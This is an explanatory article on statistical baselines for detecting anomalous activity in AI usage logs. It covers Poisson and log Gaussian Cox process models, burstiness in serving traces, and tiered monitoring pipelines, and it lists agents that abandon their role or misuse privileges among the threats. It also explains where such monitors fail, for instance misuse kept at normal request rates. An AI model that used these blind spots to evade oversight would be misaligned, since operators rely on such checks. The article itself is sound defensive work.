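# Statistical baselines for detecting anomalous activity in deployed AI systems

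## Events, normal rates and alerts

A statistical baseline for an AI system is a model of how often events normally occur in the system's usage logs. The operator (the company that runs the system or a customer that has deployed it) fits the model to past activity and compares new activity with it. If an account suddenly sends far more requests than the model predicts, monitoring software raises an alert, and a person or a program that uses more compute investigates. Because the method uses the times and counts of events rather than the text of conversations, it takes little compute to run on all activity. It also doesn't need a list of known attacks, so it can detect kinds of abuse that nobody has described in advance. Epidemiologists use similar models to detect outbreaks from case counts. Much of the evidence on how well these models work comes from epidemiology and network security, because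 operators of AI systems have published little.

### What the logs hold

An event is one time-stamped log entry that records a request to a model, a tool call (the model running a program such as a web search or a file editor), an error or a refusal. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for the company's desktop agent Cowork, lists five kinds of event that a business customer can export: a user submits a prompt, the software sends a request to the model, a request fails, a person or a setting accepts or rejects a tool call, or a tool finishes running. Every entry includes identifiers for the session, the account and the organization. Entries for model requests also include the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, the duration and an estimated cost. The text of the prompt is left out unless an administrator turns it on, but a statistical model of event rates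 doesn't need it.

One action by a person can create many log entries. In Cowork, a single prompt may trigger several model requests and tool runs, which all share an identifier. Anthropic also records the steps of subagents in Claude Code, its programming agent. Subagents are helper agents that the main agent starts, and their steps are recorded under the tool call that started them. Anyone building a baseline therefore has to decide whether to count prompts, model requests or tool calls. Machine-generated events come in bursts, which is one reason real traffic varies more than the simplest statistical model predicts (statisticians call this overdispersion).

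Cowork exports its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and traces used by many vendors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the record of a model call as representing a client's call to a model or service that generates a response or requests a tool call. The definition still has the status "Development", so names and fields may change. If a name changed, a baseline that counts entries by name would show a sudden drop to zero under the old name, even if activity stayed the same.

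### From a log to a rate

A baseline needs only the time of each entry. A probability model for a series of event times is called a point process. Its central quantity is the rate, or intensity, λ(t), which is the expected number of events per unit of time at moment t. The chance of an event in a very short interval of length dt is close to λ(t)·dt.

The simplest useful point process is the Poisson process. Its rate is known, and counts in periods that do not overlap are independent of each other. Take an account that normally sends 40 requests in a weekday-afternoon hour (an illustrative figure), and cut the hour into 3,600 seconds. Each second then has about one chance in 90 of containing a request, and the hour's total behaves like the number of heads in 3,600 tosses of a very lopsided coin. As the slices shrink, the distribution of the total approaches the Poisson distribution, in which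 the probability of exactly k events is

P(N = k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the expected count. The variance also equals μ, so the standard deviation is √μ.

If the rate λ is constant, the expected count μ is λ times the length of the counting window. The gaps between events then follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, here 90 seconds. This distribution is memoryless, so five minutes without a request do not make one more likely in the next minute.

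People sleep and take weekends off, however, so a constant rate describes few accounts for long. In the time-varying Poisson process λ(t) rises and falls, counts in separate periods stay independent, and the count in a window from a to b is still Poisson, with mean

μ = ∫ₐᵇ λ(t) dt.

Suppose the account's rate falls in a straight line from 40 events an hour at 17:30 to 10 an hour at 18:30. The expected count for that hour is the integral of the rate, which is the area under the line, or 25 events.

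In the afternoon hour with μ = 40, the standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3 requests, so most such hours have between 28 and 52 requests. The probability of 65 or more is about 0.0002, or roughly one such hour in 5,800. At three in the morning, when the same account might average 4 requests an hour, the probability of 15 or more is about 0.00002. The count of 15 is therefore much more unusual than the count of 65, but a fixed hourly limit that ignored the time of day would treat 65 as the more unusual count.

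The discussion so far treats λ(t) as known, but an analyst has to estimate it from a limited history, and the customer's habits shift from week to week. A Cox process accounts for this by modeling the rate itself as random.

### Alerts and their errors

Suppose the operator raises an alert whenever the account sends 65 or more requests in an afternoon hour. An alert on normal activity is a false alarm. A missed detection is activity the operator wants to catch that sets off no alert. Detection delay is the time between the start of activity the operator wants to catch and the first alert.

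Suppose a thief has copied the account's access key and sends requests alongside the legitimate user. If the thief adds 30 requests an hour, the expected total is 70, and the count reaches 65 and triggers an alert in about 74% of hours. The first alert usually comes within two hours. If the thief adds only 10 an hour, the expected total is 50. The rule then fires in only 2.4% of hours, and the first alert takes about 42 hours on average.

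A longer window helps detect the patient thief, because random variation grows only with the square root of the expected count. Over eight hours like this one, the account should send 320 requests, with a standard deviation of 18. A threshold that normal use would cross as rarely as the hourly one is near 387, and the thief's extra 80 requests push the total past it on about three days in four. The drawback is delay, because the total can pass 387 only late in the day, even if the thief began at nine in the morning.

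A rule that raises a false alarm on a single account once every 5,800 hours would raise about 17 every hour across 100,000 such accounts. The work of checking these alarms largely determines where the threshold can be set.

### Origins in intrusion detection

Security researchers built the first baselines of this kind for people who logged in to shared computers. Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Each user has a profile of statistics, such as the number of events in a period and the time between events, and the system tests new activity against it. Researchers at SRI International, a Californian research institute, wrote in *The Future of Misuse Detection*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, that SRI had started work on statistical profiles in 1983.

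*IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a prototype that followed Denning's model. It monitored a DEC computer at SRI using 36 measures of users, remote machines and the system as a whole. The software updated every profile daily, gave older data less weight and treated working days separately from days off, which was a crude way to let the normal rate vary with time. An earlier version used only three measures per user and compared each with its historical mean.

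The design rested on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will have to use the system abnormally. To describe the threats, Lunt and colleagues drew on James Anderson, who had written one of the earliest studies of audit logs. The hypothesis fits Anderson's "masquerader" well, because an intruder who uses someone else's name and password is unlikely to have that person's habits. It fits the "misfeasor" badly, because a misfeasor is an authorized user who abuses their own privileges. Anderson had little to offer against such people. The SRI group's answer was to compare each user with others in the same role and to plan hand-written rules for unacceptable behaviour.

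SRI later tested how well its successor system, NIDES, detected masqueraders, using programs rather than people as the masqueraders. The testers used resource-hungry programs, or ordinary programs run against a different program's profile, and checked whether the statistical component flagged them. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995), in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)*, report 101 detections in 130 attempts and a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The system therefore missed 29 attempts, or 22%. Whether the false-positive rate is acceptable depends on how often one tests. If 1.3% is a rate per test, it means one false alarm in 77 tests, and hourly testing around the clock would produce about one every three days for each program or person monitored.

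### Anomaly and harm

A masquerader is the favourable case, because the unusual activity is also the harmful activity. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detectors were popular in network-security research but little used in practice. One of their answers was a "semantic gap". A detector identifies unusual traffic, but the network's operator needs to know whether that traffic is an attack. This depends on what the particular site permits, which the traffic statistics don't show. For example, one site may forbid file sharing, while another may tolerate it as long as the volume stays low and the files are innocuous.

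Unusual activity in an AI system's usage logs can also be harmless, and misuse can stay within normal rates. Suppose the company behind the 40-request account launches a product and its traffic jumps to 400 requests an hour. Under the baseline, a count that high is almost impossible, so the alert is statistically correct even though nothing is wrong.

Suppose instead that an employee of the same company spends the afternoon using the model to write fraudulent emails rather than doing the usual work, and sends 40 requests an hour. This is exactly the rate the baseline predicts. A rate model uses only the times of events, so it gives two streams of requests with the same times the same score, whatever the prompts contain. More data or a better estimate of λ(t) will not fix this. Within the method, an analyst can only choose events more closely related to the harm, such as refusals instead of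 requests.

How much the gap matters depends on the threat. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, which describes a monitoring service for AI agents, lists threats such as runaway consumption of computing power, tokens or bandwidth, endless loops, and repeated retries. Volume is most of the harm in these cases, and a rate model measures it almost directly. The overview also lists agents that abandon their assigned role or use privileges they should not have, either of which can take just one tool call.

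*The Future of Misuse Detection* still lists false positives, false negatives and profiles that change over time among the method's difficulties, along with the chance for an insider to train his or her own profile in the wrong direction. The SRI researchers think that machine learning has succeeded in limited areas, but that the fundamental problems remain after forty years of work.

### The baseline as a first filter

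When an alert shows only that activity is unusual, a further check is needed to tell whether it is harmful. Reading the activity takes far more work than counting it, so vendors count first. Google Cloud describes a service with three layers. In the first, fast statistical detectors and small machine-learning models pick outliers from an agent's logs and reduce the amount of ordinary traffic passed on. The second analyses the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The analysis runs alongside the agent, so it does not slow the agent's answers, but it also does not stop an action before it happens. This description comes from the vendor and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and customers must apply to try the product.

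Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has published more numbers, but for general security logs rather than AI usage. Grislain, a scientist at the company, describes a pipeline whose first stage is Mambark, a model with about 97 million parameters. Mambark estimates how probable each log entry is given the entries before it, and gives less probable entries higher anomaly scores. It models sequences, not rates, but takes the place of a rate baseline in the pipeline. Out of 10 billion events a day, it passes about 10,000, or one in a million, to an AI agent that investigates each one.

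The reason for this arrangement is cost. Grislain estimates that a large enterprise could pay tens of millions of dollars a day to have a frontier language model score every security event, while each of the two stages costs tens of dollars. These estimates call for some caution, because tens of dollars spread over 10,000 investigations is a cent or less for each, which is very little for the multistep inquiry the post describes. The post also puts the agent's saving at about four orders of magnitude, but its dollar figures imply six. Datadog was still testing the system with a small group of customers.

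Mambark's benchmark results hint that such a filter is weaker against insiders than against intruders. The results are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Mambark reached 0.987 on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a standard test for finding an intruder who moves from machine to machine. It reached 0.879 on the CERT dataset of insider threats, where the culprits are legitimate users. This difference is consistent with Anderson's account of the misfeasor, but the comparison is loose because the datasets differ in other ways too.

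The second stage also cannot correct the misses of a filter of this kind, because its agent sees only what the first stage passes on. The agent might well recognize a fraudulent email from the text, but it will not see the requests of an employee who sends 40 an hour unless the operator adds another route, such as a random sample of ordinary traffic or a classifier that reads every prompt.

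## What AI usage traffic looks like and what to count

The threshold of 65 requests an hour for the 40-request account assumes that the account's counts follow a Poisson distribution. Several research groups have tested this assumption against traces, logs of the arrival time and length of requests to a language model. Much of the traffic was burstier than a Poisson process, and its usual level changed over the day and the year. Both findings affect what an operator should count.

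### The traces and their limits

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months on Alibaba Cloud's model-hosting service. Its logs record which client sent each request, and a client can be a person or an application such as a chatbot. The largest trace, in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models on another hosting platform from April 2025 to April 2026. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.48 billion requests to more than 50 models on a global marketplace for computing power, but its data has no user identifiers.

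*BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller trace that separates people's chats from requests that programs send through an API (application programming interface). It covers 10.31 million requests over 213 days at a regional provider of OpenAI's models with more than 3,000 users. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares four traces from two hosting companies and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

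All five groups wanted to make model serving faster or cheaper, and none of them labelled misuse. Their traces can therefore show how much traffic varies, but not how often a baseline would detect abuse. Some of the bursts may also come from stolen keys or other abuse, so the traces can't be assumed to contain only normal use. Abnormal activity in the data used to build a baseline is called contamination. The trace that Nixon and colleagues released contains times, users, models and token counts but no prompts, so nobody can label misuse in it by reading the requests.

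### Bursts

The usual measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Requests on a fixed timer have a CV of 0. The exponential gaps of a Poisson process have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so their CV is 1. A CV above 1 means the gaps are more uneven than in a Poisson process, typically with clusters of requests separated by long pauses.

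Suppose the 40-request account runs an agent four times an hour, and each run sends ten requests two seconds apart. The pause between runs is then 882 seconds. The mean gap is still 90 seconds, but the standard deviation is 264 seconds and the CV is 2.9.

Xiang and colleagues found CVs above 1 for three general-purpose models within a 20-minute window. Of the three distributions they fitted to the gaps between requests, a gamma fitted best for the largest model and a Weibull for the middle one, while a plain exponential was adequate for the smallest. The largest model's traffic was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but calm by Thursday. A role-playing model's traffic stayed calm throughout the day analyzed, probably because people were typing the requests, whereas programs often submit them in batches. Requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also arrived almost like a Poisson process.

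Wang and colleagues described each 20-minute window with a gamma distribution, whose CV is 1/√α, where α is the shape parameter. An α of 0.25, for example, gives a CV of 2. During working hours α varied sharply in both chat and API traffic, so an estimate from one window is a poor predictor of α in the next.

The CV doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, but the variance of the hourly counts does. If the agent in the example above keeps exactly to its schedule, every hour contains 40 requests and the hourly count doesn't vary, despite the CV of 2.9. If the gaps are independent, the variance of a count over a long window is about CV² times its mean, so a CV of 2 doubles the standard deviation of the hourly count compared with a CV of 1. An analyst who counts by the hour should therefore measure the variance of the hourly counts directly.

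In the year-long trace, Nixon and colleagues found that most models had a CV above 1 and that for many of them short gaps tended to follow short gaps. Busy and quiet periods both persisted. If single accounts behave the same way, two high hours in a row are weaker evidence of a problem than two independent high hours would be.

A rate that switches between levels produces this kind of persistence. Katageri, Rani and Sengupta (2026), in *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, simulated traffic that alternates between 50 and 120 requests per second and compared it with a Poisson process of the same average rate. The switching traffic had long high and low stretches that the Poisson traffic lacked. Suppose the 40-request account has a rate of 20 in half of its afternoon hours and 60 in the other half. The variance of its hourly count is the Poisson part, 40, plus the variance of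 the rate, 20² = 400. The total of 440 is 11 times the variance of a Poisson process with the same mean, so the counts are strongly overdispersed. This is a simple Cox process, and a log Gaussian Cox process lets the rate vary continuously.

Some published measures of burstiness partly reflect low traffic. Yu and colleagues report many models with a coefficient of variation (CV) above 1, but they calculate it from requests per minute rather than from the gaps between requests. A Poisson count with mean μ has a CV of 1/√μ, so a model that averages one request every two minutes has a CV of 1.4 without any burstiness.

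Zhang and colleagues examined clustering within single milliseconds. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the variance of the count per millisecond was 1.13 times the mean, so they added a negative binomial distribution for the counts, which has an extra parameter for variance above the Poisson level. For larger models the ratio was 0.11 or less, and they used only a gamma distribution for the gaps.

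These ratios are not directly comparable with the Poisson value of 1, because the calculation apparently leaves out empty milliseconds. The reported means are all at least one request per millisecond, which would otherwise add up to more than 10 billion requests over four months. With empty milliseconds left out, a Poisson process with the same means would have a ratio of about 0.76 for the small models and 0.11 for those with 10 to 30 billion parameters. The small models' traffic is therefore overdispersed, while the larger models' traffic looks Poisson at this timescale. Clusters of a few requests in a millisecond hardly affect an hourly count, which depends much more on long agent runs and busy afternoons.

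### Daily cycles and long-term change

Nixon and colleagues found that, throughout the year, traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings in universal time and fell at night and on weekends. Xiang and colleagues also saw afternoon peaks. In the regional trace, chat traffic followed working hours, but API traffic had no regular daily or weekly pattern, perhaps because programs sent it.

Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in total request volume. They attribute this to the platform's global customers, whose busy hours fall at different times. Individual accounts can still have strong daily cycles, so an operator should fit the cycle separately for each account, or for each group of accounts in the same time zone.

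Yu and colleagues correlated each model's request rate with its rate at the same time on the next day and found values clustered near zero. One day's traffic was therefore a poor guide to the next for those models, but this doesn't rule out a daily cycle, because sparse traffic can hide one from this test. Suppose a model receives one request a minute on average, and its rate repeats exactly every day with a standard deviation of 0.5. The counts per minute have a variance of 1.25, of which the two days share only 0.25, so the correlation is 0.2. Averaging over many days could still reveal the cycle.

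The year-long trace also shows slower changes. Daily volume rose until late summer and autumn 2025 and then declined. Two DeepSeek models that dominated the early months lost share to newer models such as Qwen3-32B. The median output shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. An operator who fitted a baseline to output tokens in spring 2025 would have seen a large drop a year later, even if the number of requests had stayed the same. This is one reason to keep updating the baseline.

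### Which events to count

Most evidence on burstiness comes from chat and simple API use. According to *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, earlier traces do not show how an agent's work divides into sessions, requests and steps. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers four Microsoft 365 services, with 121 million calls in 13.9 million sessions, or nearly nine calls per session. A session in that study has one or more turns, and one user request can start a long loop of model and tool calls.

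Counting the calls in such a loop as separate events creates overdispersion by itself. Suppose the account's 40 requests an hour come from an average of five prompts, each of which triggers exactly eight model calls. If the prompts follow a Poisson process, the variance of the call count is 8² × 5 = 320, or eight times the mean. The count reaches 65 whenever the user sends nine or more prompts, which happens in 6.8% of normal hours. A threshold meant to raise a false alarm once in 5,800 hours would raise one about every 15 hours.

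The operator could count prompts instead. A threshold of 15 prompts would give a false alarm about once in 4,400 hours. But a runaway agent can make hundreds of calls after one prompt, and an operator who counted only prompts would miss it. Counting both prompts and calls per prompt lets the operator detect both a surge in prompts and a runaway agent.

An update to the software around a model can also raise the number of model calls without any change in what people do. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of three deployed agents, found that this software made extra model calls of its own. The logs may also limit what can be counted. In the Microsoft traces, one service's turn counter was empty, and the coding service recorded tool runs and other session events but no model calls.

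Token counts track cost better than request counts do, so they are useful for detecting runaway consumption, but they vary more. Xiang and colleagues found that output lengths mostly follow an exponential distribution. If an account's requests are Poisson with a mean of 40 an hour, the standard deviation of its hourly output tokens is √(2/40), or 22% of the mean, compared with 16% for its request count. Input lengths have a much longer tail, so one very long document can make up most of an hour's total. Average lengths also shifted within a day, by a factor of up to 1.63 for inputs and 1.46 for outputs.

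Refusals and classifier flags (requests that an automated filter marks as suspicious) are rarer than requests but more closely related to harm. Suppose the model normally refuses one in 200 of the account's requests, or 0.2 an hour. Four or more refusals in an hour would occur by chance about once in 17,600 hours. Counting refusals might reveal the employee who writes fraudulent emails at a normal rate, provided the model refuses some of those requests.

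The expected number of refusals should depend on the number of requests. If the same company launches a product and its traffic grows to 400 requests an hour, it should receive about two refusals an hour, and four or more would occur in 14% of hours. If the baseline stayed at 0.2, ordinary growth would trigger an alert. An update that changes how often the model refuses would also make the baseline wrong, and would do so for every account at once.

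Errors are a weaker sign of misuse because the provider often causes them. Wang and colleagues found that more than 5% of ChatGPT conversation requests failed on average, and linked spikes in failures to bursts of load. An operator who counts errors should compare each account's errors with those on the rest of the platform over the same period.

### Which accounts to count together

Suppose a thief adds 60 requests in an hour to an account that normally sends 40. The Poisson standard deviation is 6.3, so the total of 100 is about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the operator counts only the platform's total, which is normally 100,000 requests an hour, the standard deviation is at least 316, and the same 60 requests raise the total by at most 0.19 standard deviations. A Poisson total would be that high or higher in about 42% of normal hours.

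In general, k extra events raise a count by

z = k / √(φμ)

standard deviations, where μ is the normal expected count and φ is the ratio of variance to mean. For a Poisson process φ is 1. If each prompt triggers eight calls as above, φ is 8 and the thief's 60 requests stand only 3.4 standard deviations above the account's mean. Combining more accounts raises μ, and it can also raise φ if the accounts become busy together.

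A platform's total traffic also depends heavily on its largest customers. Xiang and colleagues broke one model's traffic down by client and found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A burst in the total on a Tuesday night coincided with a peak from one large, bursty client. They conclude that a few top clients cause most bursts, while most clients remain stable and predictable. The matching times support this explanation but, without an experiment, don't prove it. A platform-wide alert may often mean that one large customer is busy.

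The top clients' burstiness and request lengths were stable over 48 hours, but their request rates varied. An operator using a baseline that predicts request rate therefore still has to allow for large swings in each big account. A sudden change in an account's usual request length or burstiness could serve as additional evidence of an anomaly.

Some activity shows up only when the operator combines counts from several accounts. If 20 accounts with the same payment card each add 10 requests an hour to their usual 40, each account is only 1.6 standard deviations above its usual count. Their combined count rises from 800 to 1,000, which is an increase of seven standard deviations under the Poisson model. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one popular model become active at the same time and suggest that related accounts may have been sharing traffic to stay under platform limits. They also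 consider a coordinated application as an explanation, so an alert on a group would still need investigation. Grouping accounts is much harder when an abuser hides the links between them.

Counting by model helps find problems that affect one model, but the counts change whenever customers switch to a new release. Yu and colleagues found that groups of models became busy together and that the set of active models changed between 54 and 766 times an hour, depending on the trace. They suggest that agents that call several models for one task are part of the reason. An operator who treated those models as independent would count one busy application as several anomalies.

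### How long a window to use

A short window allows fast alerts but can make a single agent run look like an attack. In the agent example, ten requests arrive within 18 seconds, four times an hour. Under a Poisson baseline of 40 requests an hour, the mean is 0.67 a minute and the probability of ten or more in a minute is less than three in a billion, even though such bursts are normal for this account.

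Nixon and colleagues measured how quickly users returned to the same model. About half of the repeat requests arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, around 80% within 10 seconds and 99% within 15 minutes. An hourly window will therefore usually contain a whole burst, though it may split a long session. Baselines for shorter windows need to model clustering explicitly. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, found that tool run times vary widely and make the gaps between an agent's requests irregular, so a fixed spacing like the two seconds above would be too simple.

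A long window makes small, lasting increases easier to detect, such as the thief's extra 10 requests an hour, but it can hide a brief anomaly. The 15 night-time requests that stood out against an hourly average of 4 would add only 11 to a daily total of about 500, which is half a standard deviation.

Detection also depends on when the window starts. If the thief's 60 requests arrive evenly between 14:30 and 15:30, each clock hour receives only 30 of them, and both hourly counts may stay below the threshold of 65. If overlapping windows start every few minutes, one of them will contain all 60, but the extra tests create more chances of a false alarm. Many operators will want several window lengths, and the alert threshold has to account for all of them.

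### Accounts without history

A new account has no normal rate of its own, so the operator has to estimate one from similar accounts. The SRI researchers proposed something like this in the 1980s, comparing each user with others in the same role. Suppose accounts of the same type average 40 requests an hour, their individual averages have a standard deviation of 20, and each account's hourly counts have a variance of 320 around its own average. The variance for a new account's first hour is then 400 + 320 = 720, for a standard deviation of about 27. A first-hour count of 100 is only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the 60 extra requests that were obvious on an established Poisson account would hardly stand out here.

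As data arrive, the operator can move from the group's average to the account's own. This is called partial pooling. After n hours, the estimated rate is

w × (account's average) + (1 − w) × (group's average), with w = 400 / (400 + 320/n).

If the new account sends 60 requests in its first hour, w is 0.56 and the estimate is 51. If it averages 60 over eight comparable hours, w rises to 0.91 and the estimate to 58. The formula treats the hours as independent. When busy periods persist, eight hours provide less information than eight independent hours would, so the operator should rely on the group average for longer.

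Many established accounts need the same treatment. Users in the year-long trace sent about 19,400 requests each on average, but Nixon and colleagues found that most sent relatively few, so the average mainly reflects heavy users. A customer who makes a handful of requests a week may never produce enough data for a separate hourly baseline.

The choice of group matters because clients differ so much. A group that mixes occasional chat users with large applications has a huge spread, and its average is almost useless for predicting a new member's usage. Grouping clients by chat or API use, main model and contract size would narrow the spread. Recent accounts are also a better comparison for token counts, because users who joined later in the year typically sent longer inputs. If an abuser opened the account, its history may be abusive from the first request, which leaves the group as the only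 normal activity to compare it with.

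## Learning the normal rate with a log Gaussian Cox process

A Cox process treats the rate of events as random, so an operator can use it to estimate both an account's normal rate and the uncertainty about that rate from the account's logs. David Cox introduced it in *Some Statistical Methods Connected with Series of Events* (1955). In *Log Gaussian Cox Processes* (1998), Jesper Møller, Anne Randi Syversveen and Rasmus Waagepetersen developed the version in which the logarithm of the rate is a Gaussian process.

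*Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (Montcho, Rue and colleagues, 2026) lists applications of the log Gaussian Cox process (LGCP) to earthquakes, disease, crime and traffic accidents. No published study appears to have fitted an LGCP to AI usage logs, so the evidence on speed and accuracy comes from other kinds of events, such as aircraft accidents and bicycle hires.

### A random curve for the log rate

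The model sets log λ(t) = f(t), where λ(t) is the request rate and f is a random curve. Because λ(t) = exp f(t), the rate is always positive, and adding an amount to f multiplies the rate. An increase of 0.3 in f raises the rate by 35%, whether the account was sending 4 requests an hour or 400.

A Gaussian process is a probability model for a curve f, in which the values of f at any set of times have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two functions define the model. The mean function m(t) gives the expected value of f(t) before the analyst has seen any data, for example log 40 ≈ 3.69 on a weekday afternoon. The covariance function k(t, t′) gives the covariance between f(t) and f(t′). If the covariance between 14:00 and 15:00 is high, an unusually busy hour at 14:00 also raises the estimate for 15:00.

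The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly this connection fades. A common choice is the Matérn covariance with smoothness 3/2, which for two times a distance d apart is

k(d) = v (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

where v is the variance of f. The correlation is 0.78 at half a length-scale, 0.48 at one, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three. With a length-scale of six hours, a busy spell at noon is still informative about 18:00 but has almost no bearing on noon the next day.

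### The likelihood and the need for bins

To learn f from a log, the analyst needs the probability of the logged event times under each possible curve. For a Poisson process, the probability of no events over a period is exp(−∫λ(t)dt), and each event contributes the rate at its own moment. For events at times t₁ to t_N the likelihood is therefore

p(t₁, …, t_N | f) = exp(−∫ exp f(t) dt + Σ f(t_j)).

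The sum is large for curves that are high when events occurred. The integral lowers the likelihood of curves that are high when nothing happened, so quiet hours also help estimate the rate.

The integral is hard because it depends on f at every moment, not only at the events, and because the integral of an exponentiated Gaussian process has no closed form. Bayes' theorem requires a second integral, over all possible curves, to turn the likelihood into a posterior distribution (the probabilities of different curves after seeing the data). Statisticians call this kind of model doubly intractable.

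The usual remedy is to cut time into short bins and treat the rate as constant within each one. If bin i has width Δ and contains yᵢ events, then yᵢ is Poisson with mean Δ exp fᵢ, and the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

Σ (yᵢ fᵢ − Δ exp fᵢ).

Suppose the account's rate falls exponentially from 40 to 10 events an hour over the course of one hour. The true expected count is 21.6. A one-hour bin that uses the rate at the midpoint gives 20, while four 15-minute bins give 21.5. Montcho and colleagues cite a proof that results from the binned model converge to the exact ones as the bins shrink. They describe an "off-grid" alternative that keeps the exact event times and approximates only the integral, which is typically the largest source of error.

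An operator who counts requests rather than prompts should still keep the bins longer than a typical agent run. With shorter bins, the model would have to fit each run as a sudden spike in the rate.

### A covariance for usage data

The covariance function is where the analyst describes the habits of an account. A published model of aircraft accidents offers a useful template. Solin, Hensman and Turner (2018), in *Infinite-Horizon Gaussian Processes*, fitted an LGCP to the dates of 1,210 accidents and incidents involving commercial aircraft between 1919 and 2017. Their covariance added a slow trend, a time-of-year cycle and a day-of-week cycle. For usage logs the analyst can replace the year with the day:

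k = k_trend + k_day × k_fade + k_week × k_fade.

The trend term can be a Matérn covariance with a length-scale of several weeks. The daily term can be exp(−2 sin²(πd/24)/r²), where d is the number of hours between two moments, so that it is high when both fall at the same time of day. The constant r controls how sharply the rate can change within the day. The weekly term has the same form with a period of 168 hours.

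Multiplying a cycle by a Matérn covariance (k_fade) lets the cycle's shape change over time, so last week's afternoons affect today's estimate more than last spring's do. This flexibility is necessary for the aircraft data because a strictly repeating cycle could not show how their yearly pattern changed. Nickisch, Solin and Grigorievskiy (2018) had earlier fitted the same record in *State Space Gaussian Processes with Non-Gaussian Likelihood* and found that the accident rate had two peaks a year, which had begun to fade in recent years.

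The terms add on the log scale, so they multiply on the rate scale. For example, if the trend is 20 requests an hour, the afternoon multiplies it by 1.6 and a weekday multiplies it by 1.25, the expected count for that hour is 40. If a Sunday multiplies the rate by 0.3 instead of 1.25, the expected count for the same hour is 9.6. This structure assumes that Sundays have the same daily shape as weekdays. The weekly term can fit a separate level for each hour of the week if the analyst lets it vary quickly, but twelve weeks of logs contain only twelve examples of each hour. The clock should follow the customer's local time, or daylight saving will shift the cycle by an hour twice a year.

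A realistic model also needs a fourth term, with a length-scale of a few hours, for busy periods that don't follow a regular schedule, because Nixon and colleagues found that busy and quiet periods persist. This term is also the one most likely to make an attack look like normal activity.

### Differences between accounts and known events

To let accounts with little history borrow from similar ones, the operator can write the log rate of account a as

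f_a(t) = β₀ + b_a + u_a(t) + βz_a(t)

where β₀ is the average level of similar accounts, b_a is the account's lasting difference from that average, u_a(t) is its own random curve and z_a(t) is a known influence such as a launch.

Ecologists use a similar structure. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) includes an LGCP for where a species occurs from 2010 to 2024. Each year has its own random level and random map, but all the maps share one set of hyperparameters (the variances and length-scales in the covariance function). With accounts in place of years, a week-old account would have its own curve, but its length-scales would come from thousands of older accounts. This extends the partial pooling in the formula for new accounts from averages to whole curves.

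If each event has a known probability p of being recorded, the recorded events still form an LGCP, with rate pλ(t). An operator who keeps a random 10% of requests can therefore fit the same model after adding log 0.1, or about −2.3, to the log rate.

For a launch, z_a(t) can be 0 before the launch date and 1 afterwards. If traffic rises from 40 to 400 requests an hour, β is log 10, or 2.3. The operator may know the date in advance but not how much traffic will grow. A Gaussian prior for β with mean log 5 and standard deviation 0.7 allows for growth of between 1.3 and 20 times. This prior is so wide that the baseline would be almost useless for that account on the first morning, but the first few hundred requests would quickly narrow the estimate of β.

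### The Laplace approximation

With binned counts, the analyst still has to find the posterior distribution of f. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable curve and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. Let **f** be the list of log rates in n bins, **m** their prior means and K the n × n matrix of prior covariances. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

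L(**f**) = Σ (yᵢ fᵢ − Δ exp fᵢ) − ½ (**f** − **m**)ᵀ K⁻¹ (**f** − **m**).

The sum measures how well the curve fits the counts, and the second part penalizes curves that are improbable under the prior. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Choose trial hyperparameters and start at **f** = **m**.
2. Calculate the expected count in each bin, wᵢ = Δ exp fᵢ, and put these values on the diagonal of a matrix W.
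3. Replace **f** with **f** + (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ (**y** − **w** − K⁻¹(**f** − **m**)). This is a step of Newton's method, which jumps to the peak of a parabola that matches L at the current point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until **f** stops changing. L curves downward everywhere, so it has only one peak, which the formulas below call **f̂**.
5. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean **f̂** and covariance (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹.
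6. Calculate the approximate log marginal likelihood, log p(**y** | **f̂**) − ½(**f̂** − **m**)ᵀK⁻¹(**f̂** − **m**) − ½ log det(I + KW). Change the hyperparameters and repeat from step 1 until this value stops rising.

The marginal likelihood in step 6 is the probability of the counts averaged over all curves the prior allows. Its last term penalizes flexible priors, which spread their probability over many curves that the data do not support.

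Consider a single one-hour bin in which an account sends 65 requests. Suppose the prior for its log rate has mean log 40 and standard deviation 0.3. The first Newton step moves the estimated rate from 40 to 65.2, the second to 60.6 and the third to 60.4, where it stays. The posterior variance of the log rate is 1/(1/0.09 + 60.4) = 0.014, so the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.12. The rate is probably between 48 and 76.

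For a future time t\*, let **k**\* be the covariances between f(t\*) and the values of f in the observed bins. The predicted log rate is Gaussian with

mean = m(t\*) + **k**\*ᵀ K⁻¹ (**f̂** − **m**)

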